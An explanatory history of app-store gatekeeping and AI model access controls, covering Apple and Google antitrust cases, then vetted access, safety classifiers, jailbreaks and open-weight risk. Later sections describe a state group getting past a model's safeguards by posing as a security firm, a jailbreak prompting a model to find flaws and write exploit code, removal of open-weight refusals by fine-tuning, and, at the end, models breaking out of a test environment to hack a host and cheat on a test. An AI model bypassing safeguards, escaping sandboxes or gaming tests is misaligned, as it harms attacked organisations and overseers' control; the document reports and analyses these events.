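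Some refusals mixed security with commercial interest. In April 2019 The New York Times reported that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most popular apps for limiting screen time, months after building a similar feature into the iPhone. Apple replied that the apps relied on a system meant for employers, which could let the apps' makers see children's location and browsing. The risk was real, but Apple had accepted such apps for years. The antivirus company Kaspersky complained to Russia's competition authority about the limits on its parental-control app, and in 2021 the authority fined Apple about $12 million.

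Security companies also lost control on computers, where Microsoft stopped them from altering the Windows kernel. They had never had comparable access on the iPhone. In May 2016 the German company SektionEins released an app that checked whether somebody had secretly jailbroken the owner's phone, as a spy might do to install surveillance software. It quickly became one of the best-selling paid apps. Apple removed it within about a week, saying that its diagnoses were inaccurate and misleading. Apple may have been right, since the iPhone's sandbox lets an app inspect little of the rest of the system. But Apple had built that sandbox, and it was judging a product that could embarrass it.

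Some free-software projects had licences that conflicted with the stores' legal terms. The licence of the video player VLC forbade distributors to add restrictions, whereas Apple's terms limited how people could use what they downloaded. One of VLC's programmers objected, and Apple withdrew the app in January 2011. It returned in 2013 under a different licence. The project's own rules caused the removal, but the conflict had not arisen on PCs, where people downloaded VLC directly. F-Droid faces a similar problem with Google's developer registration.

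Expert users lost the most freedom and won the earliest legal remedy. In July 2010 US copyright officials rejected Apple's objections and exempted phone jailbreaking from a ban on breaking digital locks. The exemption removed a legal threat but did not oblige Apple to help, and Apple kept fixing the flaws that jailbreaks relied on.

### What governments could ask for

In *The Theory of Generativity*, David Post doubted that Apple's store would offer Chinese users a tool for getting past state censorship. In 2017 Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store, 674 of them by the count it later gave two US senators. A VPN sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, which can get past the censors' filters. China had begun to require a government licence for VPN services, and Apple said that it had to obey local law. China also blocks VPN traffic on its networks,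 but a Windows user there can still install a program that someone passes along on a memory stick.

During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, HKmap.live showed users where others had reported police and tear gas. Apple rejected the app, approved it on appeal, and removed it days later, in October, after the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper accused the company of helping rioters. Apple said people had used the map to ambush police officers, but the app's developers said they knew of no evidence for this. Their website kept working, including on iPhones.

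Apple approved ICEBlock, an iPhone app released in April 2025 that let people report sightings of US immigration agents to other users within five miles. On 2 October 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, demanded that Apple remove it, and Apple did so the same day, citing information from law enforcement about safety risks. About a week earlier a gunman had attacked an immigration office in Dallas, and officials said he had searched for apps that tracked agents. The developer, Joshua Aaron, compared ICEBlock with navigation apps that warn drivers about police. He sued federal officials that December, alleging that they had violated his right to free speech.

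In both Hong Kong and the United States, Apple removed the app without a court ruling against it. To suppress a PC program, officials would have had to pursue its author or the websites that carried it, and the author could have defended it before it was taken down, whereas Aaron had to sue after Apple removed his app. Google also removed apps for reporting immigration agents that month, but Android owners could still install one from a website.

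### Apple's security case and Schneier's reply

Apple has argued that such powers are part of a system that protects people. In its 2021 paper *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps*, it said that allowing sideloading would attract more criminals to the iPhone by giving them an easier way in. Apple said cautious owners would suffer too, because a school or employer might require an app available only outside the App Store. Criminals could also imitate the App Store's appearance.

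The security expert Bruce Schneier (2022), in *Me on App Store Monopolies and Security*, called the companies' security arguments false and disingenuous. The US Congress was then considering two bills that would have forced Apple to allow rival stores, and Schneier said they mainly threatened the companies' "extractive business-models". He argued that a monopoly store cannot protect users from every risk and often keeps out tools that would improve their security, and that the dangers of sideloading were small compared with the benefits of competition. Both bills won committee approval in early 2022, but the full Senate never voted on them.

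SektionEins's app fits Schneier's point about security tools, but his short reply does not cover people who install whatever a caller tells them to, as victims did in Singapore. Apple's argument shows that somebody should check apps, but not that Apple must also be the only seller. Amazon's store for Android phones, for instance, had about as few unwanted apps as Google's.

### What the trial court found

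Gonzalez Rogers examined the two questions separately. Epic defined security narrowly, as stopping an app from stealing data or doing things the user had not authorised. Apple's definition also covered privacy, reliability and objectionable content, so a children's app that asked for a home address would count as a security problem.

Epic's expert pointed out that Apple's malware scans, signing rules and sandbox do not depend on where a user gets an app. The judge accepted this but found that human review still mattered for catching apps that deceive users. A reviewer can ask why a tic-tac-toe game requests camera access, while the operating system can only prompt the user to allow or deny it.

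She also found that Apple could review apps without controlling their sale, by returning approved apps to developers to distribute anywhere. Even so, she ruled in September 2021 that Apple had not broken federal antitrust law, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Epic had not shown that a looser system would protect users equally well and still let Apple earn money from its technology.

Epic won on one point. The judge held that the anti-steering rule broke California's unfair competition law because it hid cheaper offers from customers, and ordered Apple to let apps include buttons and links to other ways of paying.

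### The warning screen

Apple allowed the links in January 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal. According to the appeals court's later opinion, reprinted with Apple's petition to the Supreme Court (Apple, 2026), the company had considered two plans. One charged no commission but tightly restricted the links, and the other lifted most restrictions but charged 27%. Apple combined the 27% commission with the tight restrictions.

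If a customer makes a $10 purchase through Apple, the developer keeps $7. If the customer instead follows a link to pay on the developer's website, Apple takes $2.70 and processing the payment might cost the developer another 35 cents, which leaves $6.95. Some customers also give up on the way to the website, a loss Apple called "breakage". If 10 in 100 do so, the developer gets $625.50 from the other 90, compared with $700 if all 100 had paid through Apple. With no commission, the same 90 customers would bring in $868.50. Apple calculated how much breakage would make links less profitable for developers than Apple's own payment system, and the trial court found no evidence that any developer had used the links on Apple's terms.

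One restriction that looked like a security measure was a full-screen warning, shown to anyone who tapped a link, that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web. Apple's employees had chosen the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary", and had discussed how to make the screen "even worse". Apple required no such warning when an app sold physical goods. It also banned links that would log customers in automatically, arguing that they could leak private information, although it allowed such links for other purposes.

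On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple's privacy and security reasons were pretexts and held the company in contempt. She banned all commissions on purchases made through links and referred Apple and one of its executives to prosecutors for a possible criminal investigation. In December the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but held that a permanent ban on commissions went too far, and it sent the case back for her to set a reasonable fee. It also recommended that Apple receive nothing for the security and privacy features it offers for such links.

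This finding shows that Apple was willing to use the public's trust in its warnings to protect its income. Because it concerns payments rather than malware, it does not show that Apple's app review is a pretext.

The question in Apple's Supreme Court appeal, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), is whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct at issue. The justices agreed on 30 June 2026 to consider this question and will hear argument on 11 January 2027, according to the docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). In August Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the proceedings over the fee in the meantime.

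According to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*, Apple then proposed a 15% commission. On a $10 purchase, with the same 35 cents for processing, a developer who now keeps $7 would keep $8.15. But if the proposed rate applied to everyone, a small developer who already pays Apple 15% and keeps $8.50 would lose 35 cents by using a link. In late November, Apple and Epic were still fighting over documents. AppleInsider's *Apple hands Epic less than 1% of required documents* (2026) reports that the court agreed there were red flags in how few documents Apple had produced.

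Apple cannot charge a fee until the court approves one. In its *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026), Apple called this a "windfall" for Epic and other developers, and acknowledged that developers were adding links.

### Epic v. Google

Epic sued Google on the same day it sued Apple and did much better. Google had always let owners install other stores, but it had also discouraged phone makers from installing or promoting them, and had tried to hide this. In December 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google held an illegal monopoly. Google later argued that Apple's victory should have settled how to define the market, but the appeals court rejected this in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*. Google received the harsher judgment even though it was more open, because it had needed deals with other companies to hold back rival stores and those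 deals became evidence, whereas Apple had never allowed such stores.

In October 2024, Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play in the United States and give them access to its catalogue of apps. Google and Epic proposed a milder settlement in November 2025 that would not have required Google to carry the stores. Google has an advantage because users prefer the store with the most apps and developers prefer the store with the most users. Nancy Rose, an MIT economist advising the court, doubted that the settlement would help rivals overcome this advantage quickly enough (Tsai, 2026, *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*).

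Google and Epic withdrew the settlement in July 2026, so the original order applied. *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that rival stores could appear in the US version of Google Play from 22 July. Those stores can offer developers' apps unless the developers opt out. Google charges each store $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews and requires it to block malware, so Google still acts as a gatekeeper over the rival stores.

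At a hearing on 13 August, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and got physical shops, including Walmart. Users who did find a rival store had to tap "View" before they could see the "Install" button that ordinary apps show at once. *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Donato gave Google a week to remove the extra steps. He had already asked for monthly reports on Google's compliance (Law360, *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*).

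In Britain, app developers sought money instead, and Google agreed to pay £260 million to settle their claim for more than £1 billion, according to Law360's *Google To Pay £260M To End UK Play Store Collective Action*.

### Apple's checks in Europe and Japan

Since 7 March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let iPhone owners install apps from other stores. The act allows Apple to take security measures, provided they are strictly necessary and proportionate and protect the phone's hardware or operating system.

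Apple responded with an arrangement close to the one Gonzalez Rogers had described. A developer who wants to sell through another store still needs an Apple developer account and must upload each version of the app to Apple. Apple scans the app, and Apple staff check that it works, matches its description and does not endanger users' safety or privacy. Apple then signs the app and returns it for the other store to offer. The iPhone still blocks anything without Apple's signature, and Apple can withdraw its approval later.

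Apple calls this process notarization, but it is stricter than on the Mac because both people and computers check the apps, and owners cannot override the result.

Apple gave up some of its say over content, but rival stores could not overrule it when it refused or withdrew approval for an app. In February 2025 a pornography app called Hot Tub became available through AltStore, an independent store. Apple had notarized the app, though it said publicly that it did not approve of it. Apple had earlier refused to notarize UTM SE, which lets an iPhone run old PC operating systems, under a rule against apps that run outside code, but it approved a version a few weeks later. In 2025 it withdrew approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app sold through AltStore, citing rules on government sanctions.

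Apple also kept a source of income. Under its new terms, it charged developers €0.50 a year for each installation beyond the first million, even if the app was free. The developer of a free app with three million installations would owe €1 million a year. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting links to outside offers. Under pressure from the Commission, Apple said in June that it would replace the installation fee with a percentage of sales. It also appealed the fine.

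Even small obstacles had large effects. Epic said that about 65% of people who tried to install its store on European iPhones gave up partway, and that this fell to about 25% after Apple shortened the procedure in the summer of 2025.

Japan's smartphone law took full effect on 18 December 2025. It also requires Apple to allow other stores, but not direct installation from websites, and it lets companies justify restrictions on grounds of security, privacy or child protection. Apple kept notarization there too and charges a commission on sales through other stores. Epic had planned to bring Fortnite back to iPhones in Japan that year but held off, blaming Apple's fees.

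### Years between restriction and remedy

| Restriction on the iPhone | When it began | First effective remedy | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps only from Apple's store | July 2008 | EU, March 2024 | Nearly 16 years |
| Apps only from Apple's store | July 2008 | Japan, December 2025 | Over 17 years |
| No links to cheaper offers | February 2011 | United States, April 2025 | Over 14 years |

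Most of that time passed before anyone brought a case or passed a law. After Epic sued, Apple's customers in the United States waited more than four and a half years for links without a commission, and the Supreme Court could still change the terms. Google's customers waited almost six years for rival stores inside Google Play. As a result of the lawsuit, Google must carry those stores for three years.

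## 2019 to 2026: how fear of misuse narrowed access to AI models

Apple needed signed code, a locked bootloader and a staff of reviewers because iPhone owners hold the machine that runs the programs. Companies that offer AI chatbots mostly avoid this problem by hosting their models on their own or a cloud company's servers. People send text to a hosted model over the internet and get text back, but the model, a very large file of numbers called weights, stays on those servers. In this respect a chatbot is more like CompuServe in the 1980s than like a PC.

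### Control without a lock

Suppose that someone asks a hosted model to check a program for security flaws. The company can step in at four points.

1. Its server identifies the account and looks up which models that account may use.
2. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it judges harmful, examines the request.
3. The model writes an answer, which a classifier may also check.
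4. The company sends the answer and can keep a record, which it may later search for signs of misuse.

The company can change any of these steps for all its users at once. It can also withdraw a hosted model within hours and leave no old copies with users, unlike Microsoft's flawed bootloaders or Symbian's signed worm.

Jailbreaking an AI model means finding a way of prompting that gets past its safeguards. Unlike jailbreaking a phone, it leaves the software unchanged, and the company running the model can try to block the prompt for everyone once it learns of it. Users who dislike the restrictions have no setting to change, but they can switch to another company or run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

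### From GPT-2 to identity checks

OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, was an early test of holding a model back. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest version, which had less than a tenth as many weights as the full model. Jack Clark, then its policy director, said that the technology, once it matured, "could be used for disinformation or propaganda" (quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the Royal United Services Institute). In what it called a "staged release", OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and meanwhile shared the model with a few research partners.

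OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay had worked or the danger had been small. Two computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, so the delay cannot have kept the technology from a determined group.

OpenAI had to release GPT-2 in stages because it could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. It hosted the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers from June 2020 and admitted developers from a waiting list until November 2021. Like the App Store, this arrangement served both safety and income. OpenAI said it chose this approach because selling access would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and hosting the model made it easier to respond to misuse.

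In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring developers who wanted its most advanced models to verify their identity with a government identity document. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. It also had a commercial reason to know its customers, since it had been investigating whether people linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models' output on a large scale. Four months later, Google announced identity checks for Android developers.

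That autumn, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming tool to automate most of a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations, and had succeeded against a few. The hackers got past the model's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. A model cannot check such a story from the text of a request, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

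### OpenAI's tiers

One answer to that problem is vetted access, where a company gives stronger or less restricted models only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI started such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Ordinary accounts have the standard restrictions, while approved security workers can ask for more help with hacking-related tasks. RUSI lists two offerings above the ordinary level, GPT-5.5 with trusted access and a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber.

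Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the checks on individuals. An outside company, Persona, examines a government identity document and other evidence, such as the state of the applicant's device, to judge whether the account belongs to a real person doing legitimate security work. OpenAI then decides how much the account may do.

Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a secret stored on a physical device such as a USB security key. A criminal who tricks a member into revealing a password cannot log in without the device. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only the standard models.

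The passkey guards against the kind of theft criminals had used to get honest companies' code-signing keys. It does less against someone who passes the identity check with a false or borrowed identity, as buyers of signing certificates had done. But OpenAI can watch what an approved account does and withdraw its access, whereas a certificate authority never sees what its customers sign.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

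In April 2026 Anthropic went further. It announced a model called Claude Mythos but offered it only to organisations it had chosen, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for Project Glasswing, a programme that would use the model to find and repair software flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release.

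The argument for a head start is that a flaw in widely used software is equally useful to defenders and attackers until somebody fixes it. If the companies that maintain the software can search for flaws first, they can repair some before criminals have a comparable tool. The benefit is temporary, depends on how quickly the partners work, and goes mostly to those on the list. RUSI notes that some people saw the release as a publicity stunt, though RUSI itself treats Glasswing as part of a longer trend that began with GPT-2.

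Anthropic set these limits because of what its tests showed Mythos could do, not in response to an attack using the model. This makes the case closer to GPT-2 than to Android's response to DroidDream.

### Fable 5, from release to return

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Both have the same underlying model, but *Behold Mythos!* lists safety classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 only. So the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April.

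When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus, answered instead. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95% of sessions used only Fable's answers, so a user with typical requests would have received answers from the older model in at most about one session in 20. Security researchers' requests were not typical, and an Anthropic executive acknowledged that the company would block some harmless requests at first.

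Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to slip through, and it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A hypothetical example shows how stricter classifiers block more legitimate use. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A loose classifier might catch 90 of them and wrongly block one harmless request in 1,000, or about 1,000 in all. A strict one might catch 99 but wrongly block one in 100, or about 10,000. The strict classifier stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one harmful request could do.

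On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order covered foreigners inside the country because export law can treat giving them technology as an export. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

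Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to verify users' identities. Such an order therefore gives companies a reason to collect passports that has little to do with whether a particular user is dangerous.

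The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the technique.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's own notices do not support accounts that date the return to 18 June.

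The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Users now get a notice when this happens, and Opus 4.8 answers the request instead.

### Was the order justified?

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its faults, which defenders do every day. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

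These tests came from the company that wanted its product back, but outsiders could repeat them on the other models. They are strong evidence that this jailbreak did little harm, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked, because finding simple flaws does not show the limits of a technique.

The government gave much less detail about its reasons. The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, referred to technologies essential to national security, and Anthropic said it contained no specific details of the concern. Bove reports that officials feared hostile users could jailbreak the models to get around their safeguards. After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

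There is a stronger case for caution than the one in the letter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within days, someone had bypassed one of the safeguards. Anthropic also says that no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a universal one, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. Officials who saw the first sign of a gap could reasonably have wanted to know how large it was before leaving the model available to the world.

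The order was poorly suited to that worry, however. It was based on nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to sort its users that way, American criminals would have kept their access while allied governments' security teams lost theirs. It also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, so a jailbreak of Fable's classifiers was irrelevant to it. The fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic could presumably have trained while the model stayed online.

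The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. RUSI thinks the government was making an example of the company. That is possible, but nobody has produced internal documents comparable to those that showed Apple's warning screen was a pretext.

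After the episode, Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, but might score higher on ease of use if it only involved asking the model to find faults in code. A scale that regulators accepted could prevent another dispute over a minor finding, though the companies writing it make products it would rate.

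### Executive Order 14409

The government already had a plan for dealing with powerful models before Fable 5 came out. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, after abruptly postponing the signing of a nearly identical one in late May.

The text, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision rests on a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

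- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the executive order on AI innovation and security, a developer's partners may have to wait up to 30 days for a covered model after the government receives it. The draft that Trump shelved allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted a limit of 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) traces these changes. The order sets no date by which the public must receive the model.

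Section 3(c) bars reading this part of the order as authority for compulsory licences or advance approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray still warned that a voluntary scheme can become an expected standard once most large companies join, because the others come under pressure to join too. It added that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, because the tests are classified, and that foreign companies may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency.

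### A framework few people have read

The warning soon looked well founded. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, needed official approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said taking part was voluntary.

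Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, Constantin (2026) reported two days later in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Politico reported that the framework would exempt "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

By September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had read the rules but most open-source developers had not. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It was unclear which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

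The App Store's first developers also faced unpublished rules. An AI company can at least ask the government about its own model, but an outside hospital or software maker that wants to become a trusted partner cannot read the rules its application depends on.

If CNBC's sources are right, the arrangement comes close to the "license to code" that Zittrain feared, though it governs who uses a model rather than who may write one. CNBC relies on two unnamed people, and the official text contradicts them. But companies had already seen from the June order what could happen if they did not cooperate.

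### Anthropic pauses general releases

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

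Johnson confuses the release pause with a separate six-week delay. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), that delay applies to pre-training, the first and largest stage in building a model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. The release pause has no fixed end. It covers only general release, so Anthropic can still offer a new model to vetted partners, as it did with Mythos.

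Amodei called the delays costly, and a company does lose revenue when it cannot sell its best model to the public. But Amodei (2026) also explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a reputation for caution attracts recruits and sometimes customers, and that rivals then copy the practice. The pause may therefore have some commercial benefit. It is still unusual among the restrictions in this history because the company cited a shortcoming in its own safeguards and delayed selling its product.

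### For and against choosing users

Four employees of the American cable company Comcast argue for vetted access in a piece published by Aspen Digital. They compare it with how security researchers report software flaws. In the early years, some researchers published flaws at once, some software makers denied them, and users suffered. Researchers and companies gradually agreed that makers should have time to prepare a fix before details were published. The Comcast employees want access to advanced AI models to be staged in a similar way, starting with defenders at organisations whose failure would harm many people.

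They do not want AI companies alone to decide who gets early access. No AI company knows all the equipment that power grids, telephone networks and banks use, so a private list will leave gaps. A bank with early access can also advertise better security than a competitor that was refused without explanation. They therefore propose public rules on who qualifies, what participants must do, how access widens, who coordinates it and how to punish misuse. Comcast runs communications networks and would be a natural candidate for early access, but public rules would help its competitors as much.

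RUSI accepts several reasons for tiered access, such as letting vetted experts use a model without its usual restrictions, but criticizes how companies and governments have set up the tiers.

RUSI objects first that the criteria for access are unpublished. People who are denied access cannot find out why or appeal, and even approved security researchers have complained that they do not know what kind of access they have. RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials examine models but sets out their powers in a published law. The European rules have gaps too, since the accompanying code of practice asks companies to give outside testers "appropriate access" without defining it.

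RUSI also warns about exclusion. The June order showed allied countries that they could lose an American model overnight. European governments were already trying to reduce their dependence on American technology, and British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, had announced plans for a national model. Anthropic had widened access to Mythos on 2 June, partly to satisfy European organisations, and ten days later the American government cut off all of them. No company promise could have prevented this. Apple's customers in China and the United States had similarly lost apps when officials objected.

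The third criticism is what RUSI calls capture, meaning that governments can shape what a company sells. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone, and one that the Pentagon has just labelled a risk is poorly placed to refuse. Companies also have a reason to agree, since giving governments early access can help them win contracts.

Anthropic's promises after the Fable episode fit this description. It offered officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside their testers, and computing power for government research. Bove points out that the company was also preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its products. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so pressure was not its only reason for making these promises. The company also supports giving the government the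 legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts. It said the June order did not meet that test.

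## Open-weight AI models and the limits of central control

The US government could cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic controlled. An open-weight model cannot be cut off this way, because once its maker has published the weights, people can run them without an account, an identity check or a safety classifier. People refused by a hosted service can use an open-weight model instead, much as Android owners can get an app from a website if Google Play does not carry it.

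### The comparison with sideloading

Open weights and sideloading both let honest users and criminals use software without a gatekeeper's permission. But a sideloaded app still runs in Android's sandbox, Google can scan, block or delete it, and developer verification will soon apply to its maker. A downloaded model usually runs on a computer without these controls, so it is closer to a program on the Apple II.

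Malicious sideloaded apps and misused open-weight models also tend to harm different people. A malicious sideloaded app usually hurts the person who installs it, so a warning or a 24-hour wait can help. Someone who downloads a model to attack a bank intends to harm others and would ignore a warning.

When Google found the DroidDream malware, it deleted the malicious apps from people's phones. Nobody can do this with published weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that users can copy them and keep them forever. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open models, acknowledges that developers lose control of a model once they release it and that modified versions are hard to trace.

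Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through changes to the same weights that hold its other abilities, so anyone who has the weights can train it further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. The 2026 joint report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. If the maker supplies a separate safety classifier, users can leave it out.

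Hardware is a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, which fill 1,600 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A laptop with 32 gigabytes could hold 2% of them. Storing them all would take 12 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use a model this large will therefore rent it from a cloud company, which can identify its customers and turn them away.

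This makes cloud hosts and chip sellers possible control points. The licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, already requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. According to Sharma, the Trump administration has considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. These controls would miss smaller models that run on a laptop and any organisation that owns enough chips.

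### A lag of a few months

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models, depending on the ability measured (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The institute compared Chinese models released in mid-April with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The research group Epoch AI has put the average lag at about three months (quoted in Centre for Future Generations, *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*). Epoch used a general index of capabilities, which may explain some of the difference.

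Kimi K3 came out later that July and ranked between first and third on three independent comparisons, though Moonshot said the model still trailed the strongest proprietary ones. In September an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete software exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

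The House committee chairs concluded that people could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their own example gives a lag of about five months, which is within the British institute's range, so it does not show that the gap has suddenly closed. It does suggest how long vetted access can protect people, since the companies in Project Glasswing had about five months to repair software before anyone could download a comparable tool. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading companies have not released, so the gap with their best internal work is probably wider.

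### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and other researchers argued in 2024 that the danger of an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, hosted models and older tools. They proposed starting with a specific threat and assessing how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The next steps are to look for evidence of what the open model adds and to assess how hard the added harm would be to defend against.

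They thought the marginal risk was low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They thought it was considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open image models made these easy to produce and good defences were lacking. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it objected to the June order on the grounds that other models could find the same flaws.

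The judgement about software flaws is outdated because models have improved so much, though the method can account for that. A harder problem is that each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 5% more effective than the last one did. No single release looks important, but after ten the attacker is 63% more effective.

Evidence from real attacks is also hard to interpret. The House report cites breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use such models, but DeepSeek also sells hosted access to its models. The marginal risk of publishing the weights depends on whether the attacker needed the downloadable version and how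 much they could have done with older tools.

### Resilience

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted by other companies, the models' safeguards interfered. The analysis required sending the models real attack commands, and the companies could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

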